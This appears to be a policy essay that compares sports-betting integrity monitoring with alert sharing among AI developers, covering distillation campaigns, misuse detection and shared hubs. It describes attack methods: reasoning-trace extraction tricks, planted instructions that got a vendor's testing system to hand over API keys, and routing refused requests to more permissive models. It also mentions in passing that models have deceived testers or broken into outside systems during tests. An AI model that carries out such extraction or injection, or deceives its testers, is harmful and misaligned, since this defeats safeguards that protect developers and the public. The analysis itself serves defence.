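# Sharing suspicious-activity alerts between AI developers: design lessons from sports betting integrity monitoring

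## What shared alert systems do in sports betting and in AI

In a shared alert system, competing firms warn one another, and often an outside authority, when one of them sees signs of wrongdoing that may affect the others. Sports betting has had such systems since 2005. When an operator (a company that takes bets, online or in shops) sees unusual bets on a tennis match, it warns rival operators, which check their own accounts for similar bets. If the bets still look suspicious, the sport's governing body or a gambling regulator is also told. Developers, the companies that build AI models and offer access to them, started much later. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed their first voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,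 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

A signal is a single sign of possible wrongdoing seen by one firm, such as an odd bet or a flagged account. It becomes an alert once it passes a set threshold and the firm shares it with others. Many systems use a hub, a body that receives alerts from its members, checks them and passes them on.

Betting is a useful comparison for AI because competing betting companies share data with each other, and regulators receive much of it. The results are also public and go back years. Inside World Football's *Europe’s bookies demand better governance to beat match-fixing*, for example, gives the operators' association's figures for 2012. The Forum, by contrast, has reported "concrete safety and security improvements" from its first year of sharing without giving counts.

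### How match-fixing pays

Match-fixing means arranging the result or course of a contest in advance for an undue benefit, which need not be money. Officials disqualified eight badminton players from the 2012 London Olympics for not trying to win. *Investigation of Cases of Competition Manipulation* (2023), a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) guide for investigators, uses the case as an example of manipulation for sporting ends. Such fixes involve no betting, so betting monitors have little chance of catching them. They are also much rarer than fixes for betting profit, according to FIFPRO (2020), the international footballers' union.

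A fixer makes money because the odds don't reflect what the fixer knows. At decimal odds of 5.0, a winning €1,000 bet on an underdog returns €5,000. Those odds are fair if the underdog wins one time in five, since five such bets would cost €5,000 and return €5,000. If the favourite has agreed to lose, the bet wins almost every time, for a profit of €4,000. More generally, a fixer who stakes S at odds d, pays a bribe B and has a probability q of the fix succeeding can expect a profit of qdS − S − B. If q is 0.9 and d is 5, the expected profit is 3.5S − B, so a fixer who pays a €50,000 bribe must stake about €14,300 to break even on average. *Sports Integrity*, a slide presentation by O'Kane, then chairman of the operators' association, says that a fix gives a bettor certainty, while inside information gives only an advantage.

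In a model by the economists Bag and Saha, competing bookmakers undercut one another's odds to win business, which exposes lopsided contests to fixing by a favourite who deliberately underperforms. Evenly matched contests are generally safe in the model. FIFPRO reports that organised crime groups run most betting fixes and see them as high in profit and low in risk. Players sometimes organise fixes themselves and place the bets or find others to do it.

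An operator that sells fixed odds takes the other side of a fixer's bets, so the fixer's winnings are its losses. IBIA's *Membership*, a recruiting page from the operators' association, puts the cost to regulated operators at over $25 million a year. The Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, reports the same figure from a study of operators' data on $137 billion of betting, which found no corruption problem in 99.96% of markets. UNODC cites an estimate by Sportradar, a company that sells monitoring, that fixers made about €165 million in profit in 2021. The two estimates measure different things, and both come from bodies that win members or customers by pointing to the problem, so I would not rely on either for more than an order of magnitude.

 

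Bookmakers are usually the ones who lose money when a match is fixed, yet Inside World Football found them very reluctant to discuss the subject because they feel it damages their reputation with gamblers. A confidential channel between operators overcomes some of that reluctance.

### What one operator can see

UNODC divides a fix into six stages: intention, planning, the attempt, placing the bet, execution on the field and collecting the winnings. A betting operator deals directly with only the bet and the payout, but it holds good records of both. It has account details, network addresses, payments and the exact time of the bet, which investigators can compare with the time of the suspicious play. Fixers respond by using stolen identities, software that hides their location, and cryptocurrency.

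A bigger difficulty is that an operator has records only of its own customers. If a fixer spreads €20,000 over ten operators, each sees €2,000 and perhaps one new account, and the full pattern is visible only when all ten sets of records are combined. The operators' association designed its system to address this. According to the Council of Europe's *Mapping of Actors involved in Fighting the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* (2017), each member first watches its own bets, and when one files a report, all the others receive an alert and must say whether they have noticed similar patterns.

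Corroboration, meaning support from another firm's independent data, helped decide the case of Joseph Lamptey, the Ghanaian referee of a World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal on 12 November 2016. The state lotteries' monitoring network alerted FIFA, football's world governing body, the same day, and other monitors sent alerts over the following days. FIFA banned Lamptey for life. According to UNODC, the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban and used the detection by several monitors as supporting evidence. The court found that the betting pattern and the referee's wrong decisions were each "inexplicable if taken alone", but that each explained the other. It was more cautious in the case of the Albanian club Skënderbeu, holding that betting statistics with no normal explanation do not by themselves prove a fix. Corroboration is also weaker when it comes from monitors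 that all watch the same public odds than when it comes from operators who each check separate customer accounts.

### Who watches the betting markets

Six European operators founded the European Sports Security Association (ESSA) in 2005 to monitor betting and share information among themselves, according to the association. It was renamed the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) in June 2019, according to Affiverse's *ESSA promotes affiliate integrity with International Betting Integrity Association relaunch* (2019). IBIA is a not-for-profit funded by its members' fees. It now has more than 90 member companies, which handle over $300 billion in bets a year. It sent authorities 300 alerts about suspicious betting in 2025, according to its *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*. Its particular strength is its members' customer data, which shows who placed a bet and where.

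Commercial monitors sell their services mostly to sports bodies. Sportradar, the best known, tracks changes in betting odds worldwide. UEFA, European football's governing body, has used it since 2009 to monitor about 32,000 matches a year, and FIFA signed up in February 2017, according to FIFA's *Betting Fraud Detection System*. UNODC warns investigators of a possible conflict of interest, because companies that collect sports data sell it mainly to gambling businesses.

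State lotteries that take sports bets have their own non-profit network, United Lotteries for Integrity in Sports (ULIS). Its 59 members include lotteries, public authorities and police, according to the World Lottery Association's *A year of consolidation and expansion*. Its platform monitors about 900,000 events a year, and intelligence from members prompted 30% of its alerts in 2025, according to the World Lottery Association's *How the ULIS platform empowers lotteries and safeguards sports integrity* (2026).

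Sports bodies run integrity units that investigate players and officials. Cricket set one up in 2000 after a scandal that ended in life bans for three national captains, and tennis followed in 2008. These units can get players banned, but they have no police powers and depend on others for betting data.

Gambling regulators can compel operators to report suspicious betting. Britain's regulator has run a dedicated unit since 2010, according to the Gambling Commission's *Sports Betting Intelligence Unit terms of reference* (2018). The unit receives reports from the betting industry, sports bodies and the public. Depending on the case, the regulator shares the intelligence, investigates or supports the police, as the Gambling Commission's *Match-fixing and sports betting integrity* explains. France's regulator goes further and can monitor every bet in its jurisdiction in real time. This lets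 it see betting across operators without the operators sharing information with each other, though only within France.

### How a developer finds misuse and what it can do

Misuse is the use of an AI model to cause harm or in ways that break the developer's terms. It includes planning cyberattacks, running scams and generating sexual images of children. Developers use classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of a particular harm, because there is far too much traffic for people to read. They can also link accounts that look unrelated by comparing account data such as payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests. Human investigators then examine the flagged activity and judge whether there is an innocent explanation.

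Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the leading American developers use a multi-layer approach of this general kind, "with mixed success". Toner heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. The testimony's main example is the distillation campaign, in which a developer queries a rival's model on a large scale, often through false accounts, to train another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account on average, which might not look unusual for a busy business customer, so the evidence lies in the links between accounts, much as it does when a match-fixer splits bets among operators.

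Distillation is not wrong in itself, either. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil other companies' models for research, mostly without objection. These campaigns breached the terms of service because their purpose was to build a competing product, and request logs do not record a customer's purpose. Toner expects many possible countermeasures to flag legitimate customers too, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

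A developer that finds misuse has four main options. It can have the model refuse the request, which stops one answer. It can close the account, though a determined user may open another or move to a rival's model. It can warn other developers, so that the user meets resistance there too. It can also tell the authorities, who alone can prosecute and investigate with legal powers. The incentives differ from those in betting, where a fixed match costs the operator money directly, because the victims of an AI-assisted scam are usually strangers to the developer. Distillation is closest to the betting case, because the developer itself bears the loss.

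### Sharing, reporting and response

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people often confuse three different activities: warning a rival, reporting to a government, and responding to an emergency. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether through a user or through its own conduct. The brief gives no real AI case of reporting or response, so the AI examples in the reporting and response columns are hypothetical.

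| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of harm | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways, among companies, researchers and governments | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
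| Betting example | An IBIA member's alert goes to all other members | A British operator reports suspicious bets to the Gambling Commission | A betting company suspends the accounts of three boxers who bet on their own sport at the 2016 Olympics |
| AI example | A developer sends others a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards | A developer notifies a government office that a user broke into a hospital's network with its model | The developer closes the attacker's accounts and repairs the safeguard |

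The Frontier Model Forum has practical reasons for keeping the three apart. Companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a legal duty to report. Very broad reporting rules produce so many reports that serious ones get missed, and a duty to report does not create the staff and procedures needed to act on them. The Forum therefore wants companies to share near-misses and early warnings voluntarily, with mandatory reporting for defined incidents. These arguments are sensible, but the Forum's members would be the ones required to report, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow.

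In sports betting, the same alert can serve for both sharing and reporting. The operators' association sends it first to its members and then, if their answers support it, to a sports body or regulator. A betting alert also starts from a particular event, while the Forum describes sharing as generally happening before any triggering event. The closest AI counterpart would be one developer warning the others that a certain group has just attacked its model and may try theirs next. The Forum's agreement allows for such a warning, since the information it covers includes "potential threat actors".

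## Deciding what to share and whether sharing will help

Sharing takes staff time and exposes information about customers, so a developer needs some reason to expect that sharing will reveal misuse it would otherwise miss. The simplest reason is that activity split among several companies can look small to each of them but large when added together. This applies to AI misuse as it does to a fixer who splits bets among operators.

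### Adding up what each developer sees

Suppose three developers each investigate any customer who reaches 500 flagged requests in a month (the numbers are invented). An actor who wants to make 900 such requests can avoid investigation by sending 300 to each developer. Anyone who could add the three counts would see 900, almost twice the threshold.

The developers have to share at a lower count than the one at which each would act alone. An agreement to share only cases already under investigation would not help here, because no developer has opened one. If the counts at n developers add up to T or more, at least one developer must have counted T/n or more. For three developers and a total of 500, that is 167 requests. So a developer that counts 167 flagged requests from one customer asks the other two for their counts, and they reply however small those counts are. Under this rule, the actor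 could send at most 499 requests in all without being noticed, compared with 499 to each developer, or 1,497 in all, without sharing.

The replies matter as much as the alerts. If the actor had sent 400 requests to one developer and 60 to each of the other two, only the first would have alerted the others, and it would have learned of the total of 520 only because they replied. The betting operators' association requires its members to reply to such alerts. The sharing level also falls as more developers join. With ten developers, it would be 50 flagged requests a month, which a security teacher or a crime novelist might reach innocently, so there would be more false alarms. The combined total is of little use unless the developers' classifiers flag roughly the same things.

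Some actors do use several companies' models, though seldom in such an even split. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the messages for over 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people whom the studio paid to make video calls, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Comparing the studio's activity on each platform might have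 exposed the scheme, but adding up its requests would not have. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies involved.

A biology case in the same report involved a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its operator built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic knew of a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible because its classifier had blocked it. The competitor would have received similar requests without knowing that another company had already refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected developers and government authorities. This one round of bans and warnings did not stop the operator, who returned within days and later changed the platform to route biology requests to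 more permissive models.

The closest real match to the invented example is in the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The *Tracker* describes a China-linked hacking group that uses a relay tool to combine many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google says the purpose is to pool accounts and share costs, so any benefit in staying under alarm levels may be a side effect.

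It is harder to tell how often a rival's warning leads to a discovery. Anthropic describes how it found nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Seven came from its own investigations and one from a tip by researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. The ninth began with a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform, which led Anthropic to a single user in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of 50 and passing them off as the views of ordinary citizens. The posts never reached a real audience. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new, so one in nine is not a reliable estimate of how often such tips lead to discoveries, but the cases suggest that developers currently find most operations through their own detection.

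### What two firms can match on

Before firms can add their counts together, they need a matching key, a detail that lets two firms see that they are looking at the same thing. In betting, the key is the game. An operator that sees odd bets on a World Cup qualifier can name the teams, the date and the type of bet, and every rival can search its own records for that game, without any company having to share customers' names at that stage. The game also links bettors who have nothing else in common. Five new accounts at five operators, under five names, stand out because they all backed the same unlikely result.

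AI misuse has no public event of this kind. To find out whether they are dealing with the same scammer, two developers must compare the scammer's personal details, payment details, network data or methods, all of which can mislead.

Email addresses and account names are easy to replace. One fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic. Payment cards are harder to replace, but a card may be stolen, in which case it identifies the victim of the theft. An API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model and bills that customer for the use, may also be stolen. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' rightful owners.

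Many people can share one network address. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rival that blocked that relay would have blocked all of them. Methods don't identify anyone, so they are the easiest matching key to share, but two strangers who download the same public hacking tool will look alike.

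In practice, finding a match takes several of these details together, such as a shared payment card, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. That is much more personal information than a betting operator has to send in its first alert. If a developer sends less, recipients may be unable to match the alert to anything.

### Suspicious accounts, attack methods and model misconduct

The choice of key depends on what kind of signal a developer has, and so does the strength of its reasons to share.

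| Signal | Matching key | Who gains from sharing | How well betting compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts | Payment details, email and network addresses, API keys | The developer the actor tries next, and the actor's victims | Well for the procedure, poorly for privacy |
| Attack methods | The prompt or technique | Every developer whose model has the same weakness | Poorly, since an operator has no comparable flaw to repair |
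| Distillation campaigns | Proxy networks, payment details, repeated prompt patterns | The developers whose models the campaign copies | Best, since the members bear the loss |
| A model's own misconduct | The behaviour and the conditions that produced it | Other developers, their customers and the public | Hardly at all, since there is no suspect customer |

A developer that sends an alert about a suspicious account has usually closed the account already, so other developers get most of the benefit. The sender gets something back only if they send alerts in return, and a large developer that sees more misuse than its rivals may give more than it receives. The easiest account alerts to share are those that name a victim instead of a suspect. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and got it to hand over the vendor's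 API keys for several companies' models. A developer that learns of such a theft can tell its rivals which customer's keys to cancel, and the customer will be grateful. An alert about a suspect is riskier, because a mistake could cut off an innocent customer from several companies' models at once.

Attack methods raise fewer privacy problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that Forum members have already exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. A rival gains more from learning about a method if it also works on the rival's model. Google and Anthropic have both reported attempts to extract reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers. One attacker told Gemini to keep the language of its thinking consistent with the user's, and another asked Claude to translate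 its earlier reasoning into other languages. The two tricks are similar enough that a warning from either company could have helped the other. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, by contrast, exploited a detail of Anthropic's interface, which returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. A developer whose interface has no such reference would learn little from the details of this attack.

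Sharing also has to be fast to help. After the theft from the testing system, the same criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes to one technique. A monthly meeting of security staff would have come too late for most of them. Alerting all members immediately, as betting monitors do, suits that case, but betting offers no guide to what happens afterwards. A betting alert becomes much less urgent when the match ends, whereas a jailbreak stays dangerous until every developer has fixed the weakness, so a leaked collection of jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers.

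Misconduct by the model itself covers behaviour that no user asked for, such as deceiving a tester or breaking into outside systems during a test. There is no customer to trace. Other developers need to know what the model did, what task and tools it had, and anything in its training that might explain the behaviour, so they can test for it in their own models. The Forum's agreement partly covers this, since it lets members share information about capabilities of concern, including those related to model autonomy. Developers have the least incentive to share in these cases, because doing so embarrasses them and helps their rivals. Betting operators have never faced quite this problem, as the people they report are bettors, players and officials. A government may also need to know about such an event, whatever the developer tells its rivals.

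### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation campaigns have produced the most visible cooperation between AI developers so far. In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using new, disguised methods to extract results from American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, according to a Reuters report carried by The News.

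On the same day, Google published the February edition of its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes frequent attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini's abilities. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised it in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

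Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February and gave the most detail. Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with over 13 million of them coming from MiniMax. One of the approximate prompts that Anthropic published was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which any business customer might make. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

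Anthropic linked accounts to DeepSeek through their shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It linked others to Moonshot by matching details attached to their requests with the public profiles of senior staff, and to MiniMax by comparing the timing of requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors behaving in the same way on their own platforms. Their separate customer records provided the kind of corroboration that betting operators give one another. A shared system would need a common unit, because the figures from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could not simply be added together. Google counted prompts in one campaign, Anthropic counted exchanges across three, and the press accounts of OpenAI's memo give no total.

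In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun a more organised effort, sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sending technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and authorities. Uncertainty about competition law limited how much the three companies shared.

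By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Its two sets of figures cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
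| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total. Sharing did not stop the campaigns, but it may have slowed them. Nobody knows how large they would have been without it, and part of the rise may reflect better detection. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it closed because of a rival's warning, which would be the most useful number for judging whether sharing helps.

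The September cases better show what shared information could catch. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The service needed working access at both companies, and each could have helped the other find it. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a developer that mapped one such network would have learned about several campaigns. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, so details of the whole network would be more useful to a rival than a list of closed accounts.

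Zhipu's campaign is the strongest case for warning rivals. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to another American developer's leading model, because they thought its safeguards were weaker, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's better defences had moved the problem to a competitor, and Anthropic could see this from the grading requests. The competitor could see the questions sent to its model, but not what happened to the answers.

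SenseTime avoided much of this exposure. Its training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who had collected them from users of other companies' apps and routing services. The accounts behind those conversations belonged to other people, so comparing account records would not lead to SenseTime.

Distillation closely resembles match-fixing, but a distillation campaign lasts much longer than a football match, which gives developers more time to respond and the campaign's operators more time to adapt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

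### Commercial injury or safety problem

The similarity to betting also raises the objection that, if distillation mainly costs developers money, a channel set up for safety is being used to protect their business. Some of the developers' own statements support this. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft and says the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers rather than ordinary users. OpenAI complained to Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. US officials put the lost profits at billions of dollars a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

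Toner takes distillation seriously but doubts that it is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and told the Senate that public information is not enough to determine how much it helps them. Toner thinks a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by taking staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks.

The developers reply that a copied model may be more dangerous than the original. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that distillation can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. If the company that made the copy publishes it for anyone to download, no developer can withdraw it. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning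 ability carries over.

That finding would answer much of the objection, but Anthropic reports it in a few sentences without describing the experiments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a company that distils Claude can add its own safeguards, and that a company that has never distilled anything can release a model with none. How much danger distillation adds depends on how much more capable it makes the copy, which Toner considers unsettled. The safety case is strongest for a campaign like Zhipu's, which targeted hacking skills directly, and weaker for one that collects answers to ordinary coding questions.

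The practical risk in a shared system is that distillation alerts crowd out alerts about other misuse. Developers have a strong commercial reason to send them, and a hub could handle thousands while doing little for the people whom the dating apps deceived. Counting distillation separately from other misuse would reveal this imbalance. Giving priority to information that protects both developers' businesses and the public would also help, in line with Toner's advice to favour broad measures such as sharing threat intelligence. Information about proxy and reseller networks is the best candidate. The dating-app studio, the virologists' platform and the distillers all used such networks to reach Claude, so a developer that warns its rivals about one may protect both its own business and the public.

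## Choosing who runs the system and who must join

Somebody has to receive, check and pass on whatever developers decide to share. In betting, operators, data companies and governments have all done this job. Each may sometimes have a reason to withhold an alert, so anyone choosing an organization to run the system should ask who funds it, who sees the data, who could suppress an alert and which firms it leaves out.

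### Four ways to run a betting hub

| | Association of operators | Commercial monitor | Public body | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | IBIA | Sportradar | Britain's betting-intelligence unit | Several monitors that alert the same sports body |
| Who pays | Members, through fees | Sports bodies for monitoring, betting companies for data | Taxpayers or licensed operators | Each monitor's own funders |
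| Who sees the data | Members see their own customers' records, and the hub sees what they report | The monitor sees mainly odds, and its client sees the findings | Officials, who can demand customer records | The sports body sees every monitor's findings |
| Who could suppress an alert | The member that spots the bets, or the hub before it tells outsiders | The monitor or the sports body that pays it | Officials | No single monitor, if another has seen the same match |
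| Who is left out | Operators that don't join | Few operators, but bettors stay anonymous | Operators outside the country | Customers of unlicensed operators |

IBIA, the operators' association, describes itself as "run by operators for operators". IBIA says its members trade under more than 200 brands and its platform covers over 1.5 million sporting events a year. The operators that fund this hub are also the ones an alert may embarrass. A member might keep quiet about odd bets from a valuable customer, and the hub might hesitate to press a large member whose fees it needs. A bookmaker that takes the other side of each bet still has a reason to report a fix, because the fix costs it money. That incentive is weaker for a betting exchange, which matches customers with one another and earns commission whoever wins.

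IBIA's procedure would also make it difficult for a member to withdraw a report quietly, because every other member receives the report once it is filed. The next stage, when the hub uses the members' replies to decide whether to tell a sports body or regulator, has less protection against concealment. The public learns how many alerts pass this stage (300 in 2025) but not how many stop there.

Sports bodies pay Sportradar to watch for fixes, and betting companies buy its data so they can offer bets on more matches. These two businesses came into conflict in tennis. The International Tennis Federation sold Sportradar live scores from minor professional tournaments, where many players earn too little to cover their costs, and bookmakers used the scores to take bets on those matches. An independent review of the sport found in 2018 that the sale had made betting corruption much worse. Defenders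 of such deals reply that bookmakers would offer these bets anyway, using unofficial scores, and that a monitor known for missing fixes would lose its clients. But a sports body that pays for monitoring also has a conflict of interest, because it receives evidence against its own competition and may prefer to deal with it privately.

A public body can demand records that an association can only request. Another argument for public bodies is that they answer to courts and parliaments and don't depend on operators' goodwill. The Macolin Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on match-fixing in force since 2019, requires each member country to name a national platform that collects information on suspicious bets, issues alerts where appropriate and passes information to the authorities, sports bodies and operators. Because public bodies' powers usually stop at the border, the treaty also asks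 national platforms to work with one another. Governments have their own conflict of interest, since they tax betting and some own a lottery that takes sports bets. Officials may also hold back an alert for a good reason, such as to avoid warning a suspect, while operators who don't know about the case keep paying out.

The Lamptey case shows the main advantage of a mix. Several monitors alerted FIFA, so it would have heard about the betting even if one of them had not reported it. The disadvantage is duplication, because a sports body that receives three alerts has to work out whether they are independent observations or reports of the same movement in the odds. Each monitor may also assume that another has already told the police.

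### Voluntary and compulsory membership

Operators in most countries join IBIA by choice. Firms that join a voluntary hub want to take part, so they are more likely to answer alerts properly. But the hub can't ask too much of them, because they can leave. Firms that stay out still benefit when an alert gets a corrupt player banned, and the firms least interested in catching fixers are the least likely to join.

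In 2024, Brazil passed Ordinance 827/2024, which requires betting operators to belong to an independent integrity-monitoring body, according to Insider Sport, a trade news site. The government was in a strong position to set conditions because it was preparing to open a licensed market with an expected $34 billion in bets. IBIA, which stands to gain members from such a rule, praised it.

Requiring operators to join a monitoring body does not guarantee good monitoring. If operators can choose among several bodies, some will prefer the one with the weakest requirements. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting minimum duties, such as answering every alert within a fixed time, but making a reluctant member search its own accounts thoroughly is much harder. Unlicensed operators can ignore the requirement to join.

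Copying Brazil would be difficult in the United States, where developers need no licence to release a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, prohibits mandatory AI licensing, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. The government could still make hub membership a condition of its contracts with developers. This would work best on companies that sell a lot to the government. It would have hardly any effect on small or foreign developers, which a voluntary hub is also most likely to miss.

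### What coverage means when wrongdoers can move

IBIA has claimed that its members handle about half of the world's regulated commercial betting. Suppose a fixer spreads a stake over five operators chosen at random, and each has a one in two chance of being a member. The chance that at least one member takes a bet is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The chance that at least two members do, so that one can corroborate the other, is about 81%. On these assumptions, covering half the market is nearly as good as covering all of it.

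A careful fixer won't choose operators at random. Anyone can look up which operators belong to IBIA, and a fixer who bets only with non-members leaves nothing in members' records, whether members handle 50% of the market or 90%. Higher coverage then helps only if the remaining non-members won't take enough money to make the fix worthwhile. In the earlier example, a fixer who paid a €50,000 bribe had to stake about €14,300 at odds of 5.0 to break even. If non-members will take only €10,000 at those odds, the fixer must place the other €4,300 with members, accept worse odds or give up. If they will take €100,000, the fixer can place the whole stake with them, and the hub's members will have no record of it. So the useful measure is how much a fixer can stake with non-members at good odds, which can't be worked out from members' share of turnover.

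IBIA's half is also a share of regulated betting only, so it excludes unlicensed bookmakers. A fixer who moves to them takes some risk, since an unlicensed bookmaker may refuse to pay and the fixer can hardly sue. Large bets there may also move the odds at other bookmakers, which gives Sportradar and other odds monitors a chance to notice. This is a good reason to combine an operators' association with an odds monitor, because the association can identify bettors and the monitor can detect signs of betting beyond the association's members.

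Displacement happens in AI as well. The operator of the virologists' platform responded to Anthropic's bans by sending biology requests to more permissive models, and Zhipu moved to another developer when Claude's safeguards spoiled its results. But while a fixer can move only if an outside market will accept large enough bets, a person misusing AI needs an outside model that is good enough for the job. Almost any recent model can write messages for a dating scam, so a hub that covers only the leading developers will do little to stop a scammer who is willing to switch. Such a hub has more effect on misuse that needs the best models, such as finding new flaws in well-defended software. A developer judging a hub's coverage should therefore ask, for each kind of harm, how much worse the best model outside the hub is than the best one inside it.

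### Where the AI hubs stand

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI body that most resembles IBIA. It is a non-profit industry association set up in 2023. Member firms' fees fund it, and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is the latest full list, but the Forum's home page names only the four founders, so it is worth checking that Amazon and Meta still belong.

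The Forum has the same conflict of interest as IBIA but less to offset it. Bookmakers lose money when a match is fixed, whereas most misuse of AI models, apart from distillation, mainly harms people other than the developer. A developer whose model misbehaved in a test has a commercial reason not to report it, and its representative may sit on the board that oversees the hub. The Forum's defence is that a narrow agreement among a few companies brings together the technical teams that can use the information. It also has a policy against lobbying, which makes it less likely to become a political arm of its members. Neither point addresses the problem of a member that doesn't share. One remedy would be to have an independent auditor compare what members found with what they sent.

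In his testimony, Meserole argued for strengthening existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the answer, but the slow progress of the planned federal hub supports his argument. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Industries such as banking and electricity already have these centres, but this would be the first for a technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses.

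In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the agencies planning the centre, said that a draft memo was circulating within the government with several options still open and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch has been reported since. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel a need for a parallel group, though the Forum's members had by then been sharing information for almost a year.

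The government moved much faster with GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI tools discover. It opened on 14 July 2026, six weeks after the executive order that created it. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Department of War, and participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse collects reports, removes duplicates and sends selected ones to an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which works with software makers to get the flaws fixed. In August, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI systems were finding more flaws, faster, than ever, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

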